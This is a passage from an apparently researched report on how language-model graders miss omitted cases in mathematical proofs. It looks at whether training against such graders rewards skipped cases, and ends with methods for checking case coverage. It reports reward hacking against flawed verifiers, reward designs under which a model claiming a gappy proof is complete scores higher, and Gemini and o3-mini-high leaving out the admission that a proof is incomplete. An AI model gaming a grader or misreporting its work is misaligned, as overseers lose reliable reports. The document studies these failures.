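A likely reason is that an altered copy of an official solution still matches nearly every line of the marking scheme. An ordinary failed attempt matches fewer lines, so comparing it with the scheme shows how little it proves. Ospanov and colleagues similarly suggest that the scheme leads the smaller graders in their study to match surface wording and award most of the points on each line. The two studies are hard to compare directly because they also used different problems and prompts.

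If this explanation is right, a grading scheme could make the grader more confident in a proof with one missing case, because the proof may follow the official solution almost everywhere.

The largest reversal that bears on case analysis involved Kimi K2.5 and Problem 6, which asks for a fair way to share cupcakes arranged in a circle. The proof's human grade was 0. Without the extra documents, Kimi gave the proof an average of 0.69 points and judged the proof's analysis of Case 2 to be broken. With them, it gave an average of 7.00. Since 7 is the maximum, Kimi must have given full marks on every attempt, so a vote among those attempts could not have corrected the grade.

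This example shows that a scheme can stop a grader from acting on a fault it can find, although Case 2 in that proof was wrong rather than missing. A missing case would give the grader even less to react to. Kimi's result on this proof also fits its general behaviour over all 48 proofs, where its single-attempt scores were on average 2.24 points too high with the documents and 0.92 too low without them.

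Polished typesetting alone explains little of why graders miss flaws. In *QEDBENCH*, the grades from Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick rose slightly with the amount of mathematical typesetting in a proof, but the correlations of 0.17 and 0.16 each account for only about 3% of the variation in grades. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such preference but still passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs.

### Noticing a gap and deducting little

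Sometimes a grader correctly describes a missing case and still gives the proof substantial credit. One analysis problem in *QEDBENCH* is to find a function g that is in Lᵖ, meaning the integral of |g|ᵖ is finite, but not in L^q for any q ≠ p. The cases q > p and q < p require different features of g.

For p = 2, one can use

g(x) = 1/(√x · |ln x|)

for x between 0 and 1/2 and for x above 2, with g(x) = 0 elsewhere. Then g² = 1/(x (ln x)²), which has a finite integral over both ranges, so g belongs to L². For q > 2, the spike near 0 makes the integral of g^q infinite. For q < 2, the spike is harmless, but g decreases so slowly for large x that the integral over the second range is infinite. A solution that gives only the spike has missed the whole case q < 2.

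One solver's construction failed for q < p. GPT-5.2 Pro, the judge, wrote that the function belonged to L^q for those values and that the solver's proposed adjustment could not fix this. It gave the proof 0.5 out of 1 because the proof established part of what the problem asked. A human expert gave Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempt at the same problem 0.25, partly because it omitted the case q < p. The two grades may be for different solutions, so the difference between them doesn't measure the judge's leniency.

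A score of 0.5 is also well below the pass mark of 0.9, so a study that counts only passes would treat the judge's decision as correct. The extra credit matters when someone uses the score itself, for instance to rank several failed proofs.

The order of the grading steps makes this example harder to interpret. The judges in *QEDBENCH* first returned only a number, then received that number in a second prompt and had to explain it. GPT-5.2 Pro may have found the gap while explaining a score it could no longer change. If so, it noticed the gap too late, rather than deducting too little for a gap it had already seen.

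Other comments provide stronger evidence that judges give credit for very little work. Some solvers returned only the problem statement and an error message, and human graders gave these responses 0. GPT-5.2 Pro gave several of them 0.25 or 0.5 while explaining that they contained no mathematical argument. It had therefore detected the missing proof, at least by the time it wrote the explanation, and still gave partial credit.

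Another judge's comment does not mention the gap. The problem concerned the dual of a plane graph, a network drawn without crossings. To form the dual, one puts a new point in each region of the drawing and joins two new points across each original edge. The dual has as many regions as the original graph has points only if the original graph is connected.

Two separate triangles show what happens when the graph is not connected. They have 6 points, 6 edges and 3 regions (the two insides and the outside), so the dual has 3 points and 6 edges. The dual is connected, so Euler's formula gives it 2 − 3 + 6 = 5 regions instead of 6. The human expert gave all five solvers 0.5 because their proofs never used the necessary assumption that the graph is connected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one flawed proof 0.9, a pass, and praised its structure without mentioning connectedness.

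Some gaps pass because the rubric allows them. The general scale in *QEDBENCH* gives 0.9 to a nearly correct proof with one small oversight, and its example is the omission of a small edge case. A judge that notices the gap and follows the scale will therefore pass the proof. Such a grade is not over-crediting, since the human experts used the same scale.

Deciding whether a gap is small is difficult. ProofGrader sometimes classified a fatal error as a missing justification. DeepSeek-R1's solution to a 2024 APMO problem included the claim that a function is never negative. Direct counterexamples disprove this claim, and the whole reduction depended on it, but ProofGrader gave partial credit as if the solution had only omitted an explanation. A grader could make the same mistake with a missing case.

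Prompts sometimes leave this decision open. Qu and colleagues told their grader to give "conservative partial credit" for a plausible step with too little justification. The binary grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes scores of 5 and 6 together as largely correct with only minor issues, but a 5 counts as incorrect and a 6 as correct. A grader that finds a minor missing case must choose between the two scores, and the shared description gives it no basis for choosing.

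### Does the grader share the writer's blind spot?

A model that misses the case n = 2 when writing a proof might miss it again when grading that proof, as o3-mini-high did with its Putnam proof. One proof isn't enough to show how common this is.

In the study by Ma and colleagues, three graders each scored proofs written by three models, including its own. Each grader was least accurate on its own model's proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro over-credited its own proofs by 1.42 points on average but gave o3's proofs almost exactly the right average score. However, o3 was slightly too harsh on its own proofs, by 0.37 points, so a grader that is less accurate on its own proofs isn't always more generous to them.

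Gemini's proofs may also be hard for any grader to assess. DeepSeek-R1 over-credited them by 0.96 points, almost as much as it over-credited its own, and they were the only group that o3 over-credited. *QEDBENCH* separated these effects by adjusting for proof quality and each judge's general strictness. After this adjustment, favouritism towards the same model family was between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. Self-preference therefore looks too small to be the main explanation, although two models from different companies can still overlook the same case.

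### Graders can also be too strict

ProofGrader scored 10.8% of solutions more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. This suggests that graders do not simply ignore omissions, because if they did, their mistakes should mostly favour the writer.

ProofGrader gave some of the low scores because it required too much detail. It sometimes treated an omitted trivial step as a break in the argument and rejected everything that followed. In one geometry solution, o3 mislabeled a point, and the grader marked all the later angle relations as unjustified. So the grader can detect missing material between two written steps, but a missing branch is different because the surrounding branches can all be complete.

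Graders also deducted marks twice for the same error. A solution by DeepSeek-R1 to a 2022 Putnam problem analysed several cases correctly but ended with an incorrect final expression. ProofGrader gave no marks for the checkpoints that depended on that expression and then subtracted more for a major error, so the score fell towards zero even though the solution had made real progress.

A judge can even report a missing case that the hypotheses exclude, as happened with the right angle in o4-mini's trapezoid proof.

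Whether a model grades too generously or too harshly depends on the model and the subject. In combinatorics, where proofs often depend on listing every possibility, Llama 4 Maverick's scores in *QEDBENCH* were 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were too harsh by 0.14 and 0.15, apparently because they penalized proofs that left out routine steps. Missed cases might account for some of the generosity in combinatorics, but the benchmark doesn't separate them from other faults.

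A realistic overall pass rate can hide both kinds of error. Human experts in *QEDBENCH* passed 67.7% of the proofs and DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2%, the closest match of any judge. But DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. Out of 100 proofs, this means:

| Experts' verdict | Proofs | Passed by DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 68 | 59 |
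| Fail | 32 | 13 |
| Total | 100 | 72 |

The total looks about right because nine wrongly rejected proofs partly cancel thirteen wrongly accepted ones. The wrongly accepted proofs matter more than the total to someone relying on the judge to catch gaps.

Judges also differ widely. When Guo and colleagues had three judge models assess the same model's proofs of the 200 problems in RFMDataset, the judges passed 37%, 56.5% and 65.5% of them. So the most lenient judge must have passed at least 57 proofs that the strictest failed. These rates don't show which judge was right, or whether the disputed proofs had missing cases.

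Grading also seems to become harder as proofs improve. Ma and colleagues found that ProofGrader's average error was 0.43 points on proofs by two small models, compared with 0.93 on proofs by stronger models. They attribute the difference to the roughly 70% of the small models' proofs that scored 0 and were easy to recognise as worthless. A nearly complete proof that misses one case is much harder to tell from a correct one.

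## Does training against a model grader reward skipped cases?

In reinforcement learning, the grader's score is the reward. If proofs that omit a case score higher on average than proofs that attempt it and sometimes get it wrong, training pushes the model towards omitting the case. The conditions under which this can happen can be worked out with simple arithmetic, but no published study seems to have measured whether it does happen when models learn to write proofs. Several projects provide partial evidence.

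### Skipping a case or attempting it

Suppose a model has a proof that is complete except for one hard case. All the numbers in this example are invented.

- If the model skips the case, the grader notices with probability 0.3 and deducts 1 point. The expected loss is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 points.
- If the model attempts the case, it makes a mistake with probability 0.2. The grader sees a mistake with probability 0.8 and deducts 3 points. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.48 points.

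Skipping therefore scores better on average, even though four out of five attempts would have completed the proof. Any one of the following changes to the grader would reverse the result.

| Change to the grader | Attempting pays if |
|---|---|
| It notices omissions more often | the probability rises from 0.3 to above 0.48 |
| It deducts more for an omission | the deduction rises from 1 to above 1.6 |
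| It deducts less for a mistake | the deduction falls from 3 to below 1.875 |

Better detection alone does not always remove the incentive to skip a case. A grader that caught every omission and every mistake would make attempting the better option here, with a loss of 0.6 against 1 for skipping. But if the model got the case wrong more than a third of the time, skipping would still lose less on average, because the marking scheme deducts three times as much for a mistake as for an omission. A scheme could avoid this by never deducting more for a failed attempt at a case than for leaving it out, unless the rest of the proof relies on the mistake.

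The calculation leaves out several things. Training makes whatever scored well more likely, without the model comparing the two options. The chance of a mistake also varies from case to case. It is close to zero for a trivial case, so writing one out carries little risk, and the incentive to skip is strongest for hard cases. But a hard case is often worth more points, so omitting it can lose much more than 1 point.

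Training may also compare proofs with one another. In Qu and colleagues' method, a proof's reward counts only relative to the average for the 16 proofs of the same problem. If all 16 miss the same case and lose a point for it, the deduction has no effect on training. Scoring every proof too high by the same amount has no effect either. Qu and colleagues therefore subtracted each problem's average score before comparing possible graders with human markers. On 438 human-graded solutions, GPT-OSS-20B, the grader they chose, was still off by 1.21 points on average, which is more than the usual deduction for a trivial missing case.

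### Rewarding a model for admitting a gap

A model could also submit the incomplete proof and admit that a case is missing. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward that encourages this.

The team first trained the grader, which they call a verifier. Mathematical experts scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1, 0.5 or 0, on the scale that *PAPO* later adapted. The team trained the verifier to predict these scores, with a reward of 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's. A verifier could earn this reward by guessing the right score and inventing a fault to justify it. To prevent this, the team trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96,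 and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

The meta-verifier discourages false alarms, such as the objection about a right angle in o4-mini's trapezoid proof. It does not discourage oversights, because it is instructed to accept a report of no errors even if the proof has obvious ones. Only the experts' scores penalised a verifier for overlooking a missing case, and Shao and colleagues replaced those scores with automatic labels in the last two rounds of training. The verifier examined each new proof several times, and the proof received a 1 if the meta-verifier confirmed none of the reported faults. If every examination overlooked the same missing case, the proof would therefore be labelled complete. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figures.

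The team then trained the proof-writing model, which had to submit a proof together with its own assessment and score. Its reward was

R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |t − s|)m,

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, t is the model's own score, and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. A complete proof that the model and the verifier both score as 1 earns the maximum reward of 1.

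Now suppose the proof misses a case and so deserves a score of 0.5. The meta-verifier's instructions allow m = 1 even for a false claim of completeness. If m = 1 throughout, the rewards are as follows.

| | Verifier notices the gap | Verifier overlooks it |
|---|---|---|
| Model claims the proof is complete | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Model admits the gap | 0.62 | 0.88 |

Admitting the gap raises the reward by 0.12 if the verifier detects the gap and lowers it by 0.12 otherwise, so the honesty reward favors admission only for gaps that the verifier detects more than half the time. With the earlier detection probability of 0.3, a false claim of completeness receives 0.85 on average and an admission receives about 0.80. Changing the weight of 0.24 would change the gain and the loss equally, so the threshold would stay at one half.

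Training against a model grader may still help with skipped cases. Shao and colleagues found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in a single response tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. After training, the model typically identified the real flaws in its own proof when it failed to fully solve a competition problem.

Experts also graded some of the finished model's work, including its answers to the 2024 Putnam Competition, which earned 118 of 120 points. That is good evidence against widespread hidden gaps in those proofs. However, they were the highest-ranked proofs from a long search, and those for the fully solved problems had each passed 64 checks, so they may be much better than a typical single attempt. On 91 easier problems, where the model could not revise its proofs, the published scores come from the verifier. Those scores would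 also have risen if training had taught the model to exploit the verifier's blind spots.

### Picking the best of 16 proofs

Researchers can test a possible reward with less compute than training takes by having a grader choose among finished proofs. In the best-of-16 test by Ma and colleagues, the proofs chosen by ProofGrader, which grades from 0 to 7, averaged 4.14 points. The correct-or-incorrect grader's choices averaged 2.48 and perfect selection would have averaged 4.62, so ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap.

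This shows that ProofGrader can usually pick a good proof from 16 attempts. The averages don't show how often it chose a proof with a missing case over a complete one. Training is also a harder test than selection, because it changes the model that writes the proofs. A fault the grader misses may be rare among 16 proofs from a fixed model but become common over thousands of rewarded attempts. Even in this test, some methods that compared proofs in pairs showed signs of choosing worse proofs as the number of candidates grew, though ProofGrader did not.

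### Do grader scores and expert scores drift apart during training?

The direct test is to have experts and the training grader score the same proofs throughout training. If the grader's scores kept rising while the experts' scores levelled off or fell, the model would be learning to raise its score without writing better proofs, which is called reward hacking. Since experts can't grade every proof in an experiment, researchers usually rely on a model grader that others have calibrated against experts, as *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) points out.

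Qu and colleagues followed this pattern with QED-Nano. GPT-OSS-20B supplied the training reward, and Gemini 3 Pro scored the model on separate benchmarks. Both sets of scores rose. After training, an experienced human evaluator from the team read a sample of proofs and found "no clear evidence of reward hacking" against Gemini. The evaluator agreed with Gemini on most problems, although Gemini sometimes graded slightly more generously.

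The evaluator's notes do include examples of Gemini giving too much credit to solutions that cover only some cases. One 2025 IMO problem asks which player can win a game for each value of a number λ. Gemini gave QED-Nano partial credit for a strategy that works for only some values, but the human gave it 0. However, the check compared human scores with Gemini's, not with those of the grader that supplied the reward.

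In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with the DeepSeekMath-V2 reward but set the self-assessment weight to zero. During training, both the reward and the scores GPT-5.5 gave it on 133 other problems rose. A system that combined three versions of Nemotron then entered the 2026 IMO, where official markers gave it 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. The system's own verifier and a separate jury of three models from other companies had each estimated about 32. The overestimates came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, which the official markers gave 1 point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the overestimates to a "shared blind spot" in model graders.

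In an audit of 300 proofs from other problems, they also found a symmetry error that Nemotron had missed. The system's competition test accepted a proof only if two versions of Nemotron gave it full marks in all 16 of their judgments. It accepted 25 proofs, and the jury gave 23 of them 7 points. One of the other two got 0 because it relied on an invalid symmetry between columns, and a counterexample showed that its answer was wrong. Each of the three versions of Nemotron had given this proof full marks in all eight of its judgments. If these judgments had been used as a training reward, the proof would have received the maximum reward every time despite the invalid step.

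The same test also rejected 81% of the proofs that the jury considered correct. Using such a test as a reward would discourage gaps, but it would also leave most complete proofs unrewarded.

### Evidence from other kinds of task

Training against a flawed grader can make a model less accurate. In one set of small controlled runs in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training raised the share of answers that the verifier accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong at the start, so training only had to reinforce an existing fault.

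*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict which tricks a model will learn by measuring, before training, how often the judge wrongly accepts each trick and how often the model already produces it. Only 19 of the starting model's 174,760 responses contained any of the 14 kinds of trick in the study. Models already skip cases without being trained against a grader, however, so a lenient grader could start rewarding these omissions immediately.

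A better grader can narrow the gap between reward and quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with two graders and compared the rewards with the judgments of a reference panel. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel 76–82% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B did so 92% of the time. With GPT-4o-mini, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Using GPT-OSS-120B reduced the gap but didn't eliminate it.

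Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, did not need a panel because they chose a task where a program can compute the true score. A model had to explain why a computer system's access rules allowed or blocked a request, and the program could determine exactly which facts mattered. One flawed verifier checked whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite more facts, and the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Using a language model as the judge caused no such drop, apparently because it still ranked better explanations above worse ones.

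This is roughly the opposite of a missing case, because the flawed verifier overlooked unnecessary material and the model added more of it. A proof grader that checks only the written lines misses omissions, so one would expect training against it to increase them. None of the seven flawed verifiers that Arunkumar and colleagues tested had this fault.

### Is the model gaming the grader?

An omitted case doesn't by itself show that training rewarded the omission. The model may have been unable to prove the case, or may never have noticed it. One of QED-Nano's proofs shows how hard it is to tell. The problem asks for all polynomials P with leading coefficient 1 such that, for every nonzero real x,

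P(x) + P(1/x) = (P(x + 1/x) + P(x − 1/x))/2.

QED-Nano correctly showed that P contains only even powers, so its degree is 2m for some m. It then compared the coefficients of x²ᵐ⁻⁴ on both sides. On the right, this coefficient is P's coefficient plus m(2m − 1), which comes from expanding the leading term. If m > 2, the left side has only P's coefficient, because P(1/x) contains no positive powers of x. The two sides therefore can't be equal, so there are no solutions with m > 2.

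At m = 2, however, x²ᵐ⁻⁴ is the constant term, and P(1/x) also contributes to it. If c is the constant term of P, the equation becomes 2c = c + 6, so c = 6, and x⁴ + ax² + 6 is a solution for every real a. QED-Nano's proof left out this contribution and so missed valid solutions. The model grader gave the proof 6 points, and the human evaluator gave it 4.

QED-Nano seems able to handle the m = 2 case it missed, because it did so correctly when it had more computing time to check and revise its work. The model it was trained from also found the right answer by trying small examples, though it proved so little that it earned only 1 point. QED-Nano may not have noticed the exception, or training may have made it less likely to try small examples. One attempt by each version isn't enough to tell.

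Three tests would help separate the explanations.

| Test | Model can't prove the case | Model didn't notice it | Training taught it to skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask it to prove the missing case alone | It fails | It succeeds | It succeeds |
| Ask it to list the cases without proving them | It may list the case | It omits the case | It may list the case |
| Count omissions before and after training | No increase | No increase | An increase |

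The number of skipped cases before and after training is the most informative measure, because a model can learn to skip cases without intending to deceive. If proofs written without checking for exceptions score as well as careful ones, training may make the model stop checking. It would then fail to list the case, just like a model that had never noticed it. To show that the grader caused the increase, researchers would also need to train a second copy of the model with a grader that reliably deducts points for omissions.

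The blogger at Lemmata ran the first test on o3-mini-high, which proved the case n = 2 of the Putnam problem when asked about it directly. Inability therefore does not explain why it skipped the case in that proof. Qu and colleagues compared models to assess a faulty geometry proof that Gemini had given 7 points and the human grader 0. They concluded that the proof was not deliberate reward hacking because other models often tried similar approaches. This is reasonable evidence against a trick unique to QED-Nano, but the other models may have learned the same habit from similar rewards.

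None of the three proof-training projects publishes a count of missing cases before and after training. Such a count would take much less work than full expert grading if researchers chose problems whose necessary cases they already knew. For the polynomial problem, a reader would only have to check whether each proof treats m = 2 separately.

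## How can one check that a case split covers everything?

A reader who already knows which cases a proof needs can check them off one by one. Otherwise, the reader has to look for an object that the theorem allows but no case covers. Much of this work is mechanical, and a computer can sometimes do the search.

### The procedure

1. Write down every variable and the full range that the hypotheses allow.
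2. For each case, write down the condition under which its argument works.
3. Negate "case 1 or case 2 or …". The result is "not case 1, and not case 2, and …".
4. Look for an object in the range from step 1 that satisfies this negation. Any such object belongs to a missed case. If there is none, the split is exhaustive.

For example, suppose someone claims that every positive integer n that is not a multiple of 4 is a sum of three squares, where 0 counts as a square. The proof has three cases: n even, n ≡ 1 (mod 4) and n ≡ 3 (mod 8).

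The negation is that n is odd, n ≢ 1 (mod 4) and n ≢ 3 (mod 8). An odd number that doesn't leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 must leave 3, so it leaves 3 or 7 when divided by 8. The last condition rules out 3, so n ≡ 7 (mod 8). The smallest such n is 7, which is allowed because it is not a multiple of 4.

The claim is true in all three of the proof's cases, by a theorem of Legendre, but it is false at 7. The only squares up to 7 are 0, 1 and 4, and no three of them add up to 7, even with repeats. The claim fails throughout the missed case, because squares leave remainder 0, 1 or 4 on division by 8, and three such remainders never add up to 7 modulo 8.

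The first step prevents false alarms, such as the objection about a right angle in o4-mini's trapezoid proof, where the hypotheses excluded the supposedly missing case. The condition in the second step has to come from the argument, not from the heading above it. The heading of o3-mini-high's Putnam argument would be "n ≥ 2", but its last step needs n ≥ 3. Negating n ≥ 3 leaves n = 2 as the uncovered case. A case that the proof skips "by symmetry" or "by analogy" counts as covered only if that justification passes the tests for such claims.

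### Conditions hidden inside a branch

Many conditions come from ordinary steps that don't look like case splits. The table lists some typical steps and the value to test for each.

| Step in the proof | What it needs | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| "Let p be the smallest prime factor of n" | n ≥ 2 | n = 1 |
| "1 + r + … + rⁿ⁻¹ = (rⁿ − 1)/(r − 1)" | r ≠ 1 | r = 1 |
| "Let a be the largest number and b the next, so a > b" | no tie for the largest | a = b |
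| "By Bernoulli's inequality, (1 + x)ⁿ ≥ 1 + nx" | x ≥ −1, in the usual statement | x < −1 |

The first three rows concern the smallest allowed value, a zero denominator and equality. The last row concerns the range in which a lemma holds, which is easy to overlook when the lemma has its own variable.

Take the claim that n! is not a perfect square for any positive integer n. A short proof uses Bertrand's postulate, which states that for every integer m ≥ 1 there is a prime p with m < p ≤ 2m. Let m be n/2, rounded down. Then p ≤ n, but 2p ≥ 2m + 2 > n, so p is the only multiple of p among 1, 2, …, n. Therefore p divides n! exactly once, but a prime divides a perfect square an even number of times.

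The lemma requires m ≥ 1, which means n ≥ 2 in the theorem. This leaves n = 1 uncovered, and the claim fails there because 1! = 1 is a perfect square. The claim is true only for n ≥ 2.

### When a computer can do the search

In the split for sums of three squares, every condition depends only on the remainder when n is divided by 8, so testing the remainders 0 to 7 shows whether the split covers all integers. The even case covers 0, 2, 4 and 6, the second case covers 1 and 5, the third covers 3, and no case covers 7. The same method works for any split by remainders, with the least common multiple of the divisors in place of 8.

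In other infinite ranges, trying examples can reveal a gap but can't rule one out. Suppose a proof about positive numbers x and y has the cases

x ≥ 2y, y ≥ 2x, and x + y ≥ 4|x − y|.

At least one condition holds for every pair of whole numbers from 1 to 6, so a search of all 36 pairs finds no uncovered case. But x = 7 and y = 4 satisfy none of the conditions, since 7 < 8, 4 < 14 and 11 < 12. *Theorist Toolbox*, a 2026 paper on using language models in economic theory, similarly cautions that a model verifier that fails to break a claim has not certified it.

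To check the split algebraically, suppose x ≥ y. The first case fails if x < 2y, and the third fails if x + y < 4(x − y), which simplifies to x > 5y/3. The split therefore misses 5y/3 < x < 2y and, by symmetry, 5x/3 < y < 2x. If the third condition had a 3 in place of the 4, it would fail only for x > 2y, which the first case covers, so the split would be exhaustive.

An SMT solver such as Z3, a program that solves logical and arithmetic constraints, can check a case split automatically. The user enters the hypotheses and the negation of each case. Any solution the solver finds is a missed case. If it proves that none exists, the split is exhaustive. It may also stop without an answer.

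Whether the search is guaranteed to reach an answer depends on the kind of condition. Some methods always reach an answer for linear equations and inequalities over the integers or the real numbers. Others do so for polynomial conditions over the real numbers, though they can take impractically long. For polynomial equations over the integers, Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no algorithm can always decide whether a solution exists. A split of all functions, graphs or diagrams usually needs a human argument, unless someone can reduce it to conditions on numbers.

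The same distinction applies to "Determine all" problems. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) separates checking that every proposed answer works from checking that no answer is missing. In one example, the model proposed only a = 2 when a = 0 was also correct. Substituting 2 into the problem revealed no error, but comparing the proposed answer with a symbolic solver's full solution set revealed the missing 0. In a run on 20 problems, a check based on sample values wrongly passed three answers, each time because the sample didn't include the missing value or interval. These tests are small, and the model alone solved all 20 problems in each of three runs, while the system with the checks solved 16, 15 and 13.

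Research on software gives an idea of how often a large but limited search misses a counterexample. *FCP* (2026) tested model-written programs against formal requirements on every input within a limited range, then attempted proofs for all inputs. Of the 1,535 requirements that passed the limited test, the proofs confirmed 1,517 and refuted 7. The other 11 held for inputs up to a new limit, but 4 of them fail beyond it. The limited search was wrong less than 1% of the time, but a single counterexample is enough to make a proof by cases fail.

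A solver also can't detect whether the user entered the wrong conditions. In *FCP*, two separate translations of a gift-card task contained the same misreading, so the proofs verified the programs against the misread requirements. Similarly, if someone enters "n ≥ 2" for the Putnam argument, the solver will report that the split is exhaustive. It checks only whether the conditions cover the range. A proof assistant would also require a proof that each branch works under its condition.

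### Asking a model to check its own proof

In most experiments, researchers have asked models to be careful in general, without asking which cases a proof covers. Guo and colleagues tried three such prompts on the 200 problems in RFMDataset. The first told the model to draft a proof, check the logic of each step and correct any mistakes. The second demanded complete rigour and proofs of all nontrivial theorems, and the third combined both. The table shows the share of problems proved correctly.

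| Model | Problem only | Check each step | Full rigour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 37.0% | 36.0% | 32.5% | 37.5% |
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | 24.5% | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% |
| o4-mini | 21.0% | 24.5% | 20.5% | 23.5% |

One problem is half a percentage point, so DeepSeek-R1-0528 proved one more problem with the best prompt and nine fewer with the worst. Doubao proved nine more with the combined prompt. Each figure comes from a single attempt per problem, so differences of this size could be partly chance. Guo and colleagues also report a "Best" figure of 42% for DeepSeek-R1-0528, but they chose the most successful prompt for each school level after seeing the results.

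None of the prompts mentions cases, endpoints or small values, so the experiment doesn't test the coverage procedure. It is good evidence, though, that a general request for rigour doesn't reliably help.

In *Proof Left as an Exercise for the Reader*, the blogger at Lemmata gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the 12 problems of the 2024 IMO and the 2025 USAMO, with instructions to end with a fixed sentence if it could not find a complete proof. It proved three problems and ended with the sentence on three others. It failed to prove the remaining six but left the sentence out.

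The blogger then showed each of the nine solutions without an admission to Gemini in a fresh session and asked whether it was largely complete or had significant gaps. Gemini accepted the three correct proofs and rejected four of the six faulty ones. It found a gap in one of the other two but judged it not critical. With the same prompts, o3-mini-high also left six failures unreported, and a fresh session caught only one of them.

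The blogger had adjusted the method on these problems, so he repeated it with Gemini on the 12 problems of the 2024 Putnam Competition. Eight solutions passed both checks, and he judged seven of them correct. He graded everything alone and warned that he could have misjudged a few. Checking a solution again in a fresh session seems worthwhile, but he didn't ask Gemini in either question to name the values that no case covered.

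### Adding more judges

If one model judging a proof overlooks a missing case, another may catch it. Grayzel tested three inexpensive models as judges, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B, on the 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench. Each judge received a reference solution, and a proof needed 6 points to pass.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges must pass the proof | 0.855 | 0.777 |
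| At least two judges must pass it | 0.744 | 0.912 |

Precision is the share of accepted proofs that the experts had passed, and recall is the share of expert-passed proofs that the rule accepted. Requiring all three judges to agree left fewer bad proofs among those accepted, but it rejected 76 proofs that the experts had passed and still accepted 45 that they had failed.

That is far more than one would expect from unrelated mistakes. The published precision and recall imply that the three judges individually passed about 63, 120 and 183 of the 659 proofs that experts had failed. If their mistakes were independent, the expected number of proofs wrongly passed by all three would be

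659 × (63/659) × (120/659) × (183/659) ≈ 3.

Part of the excess comes from the grading scale. Experts gave 32 of the 45 proofs a 4 or a 5, scores the judges were not allowed to give, so some judges may have rounded up to a pass. That still leaves 13 proofs, well above 3. The study doesn't classify the faults, so it is unclear how many of these proofs missed a case.

Suppose every judge overlooks the same 20% of missing cases, and each independently overlooks 30% of the rest. One judge then overlooks 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44% of all missing cases. The share that three judges all overlook is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3³, or about 22%. Adding more judges can't bring this share below 20%, because they would all overlook the same 20% of cases.

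Nie and colleagues observed a similar limit when they took repeated votes from one model. The share of invalid proofs caught levelled off as they added votes. In a test with GPT-OSS-120B on a set of Putnam problems, allowing at most 5% of valid proofs to be rejected, voting caught 38.4% of invalid proofs. Their two-part checker, whose first component proposes errors for the second to judge, caught 70.4%. This second figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 14 points when they resampled the data. Training the checker's second component raised the share it caught to 89.6%.

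This approach suits missing cases because a witness is a very specific error. Once someone proposes n = 7, the checker only has to confirm that the hypotheses allow 7 and that no branch applies to it. Proposing the witness is harder because the first component examines the whole solution and then smaller and smaller pieces of it, and a case the writer omitted isn't in any piece. The component would have to find the case by comparing the whole solution with the problem.

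### Listing the requirements first

A grader could reduce this difficulty by listing the required cases before it sees the proof. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with steps instead of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorts known solutions of a problem into groups, breaks the solutions into their main steps and divides the 7 points among the steps. It can do this before seeing the proof. It then finds the group most similar to the proof and grades accordingly.

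With a similar reference solution and a list of steps, the average difference from human scores on model-written solutions to the 2025 IMO and USAMO fell from 2.32 points to between 1.26 and 1.50, depending on how the model divided the points. With the solution alone, it fell only to 2.27. Choosing a similar solution should also help with cases that only one method requires, such as n = 2 and n = 3 in the proof by Descartes' rule.

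But most of this gain probably doesn't come from catching missing cases in nearly complete proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues found that even the simple grader could separate complete proofs from incomplete ones, and that the lists mainly helped it give fairer partial credit. They don't separately report how often graders flagged a missing case when there was none, though they note that every method gave 6 or 7 points to correct solutions in a second set of problems.

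Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, wrote prompts that explicitly mention missing cases. In one, "Entailment Analysis", the grader must first state what the problem requires, then what the proof actually proves, then any gap between the two. Missing cases come first in the prompt's list of possible gaps. However, the grader receives the problem and the proof together, so the proof may still influence its account of what the problem requires.

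Another approach is to prompt the grader to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs repairs. This targets a common failure in which the grader supplies a missing argument itself and then accepts the proof. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B made this mistake with an ordinary grading prompt but identified an incomplete case analysis with the repair prompt.

Running several of these prompts separately catches more errors than running one. With a set of 12, GPT-OSS-120B found the error in 137 of 140 faulty proofs, counting a proof if the model found its error with any of the prompts. With only the strictest prompt, it found the error in 108. The model also rejected correct proofs, up to 37.3% of them on a single prompt. Combining all 12 into one long prompt worked about as well as an ordinary grading prompt, which suggests that "check for missing cases" does little as one item in a long list.

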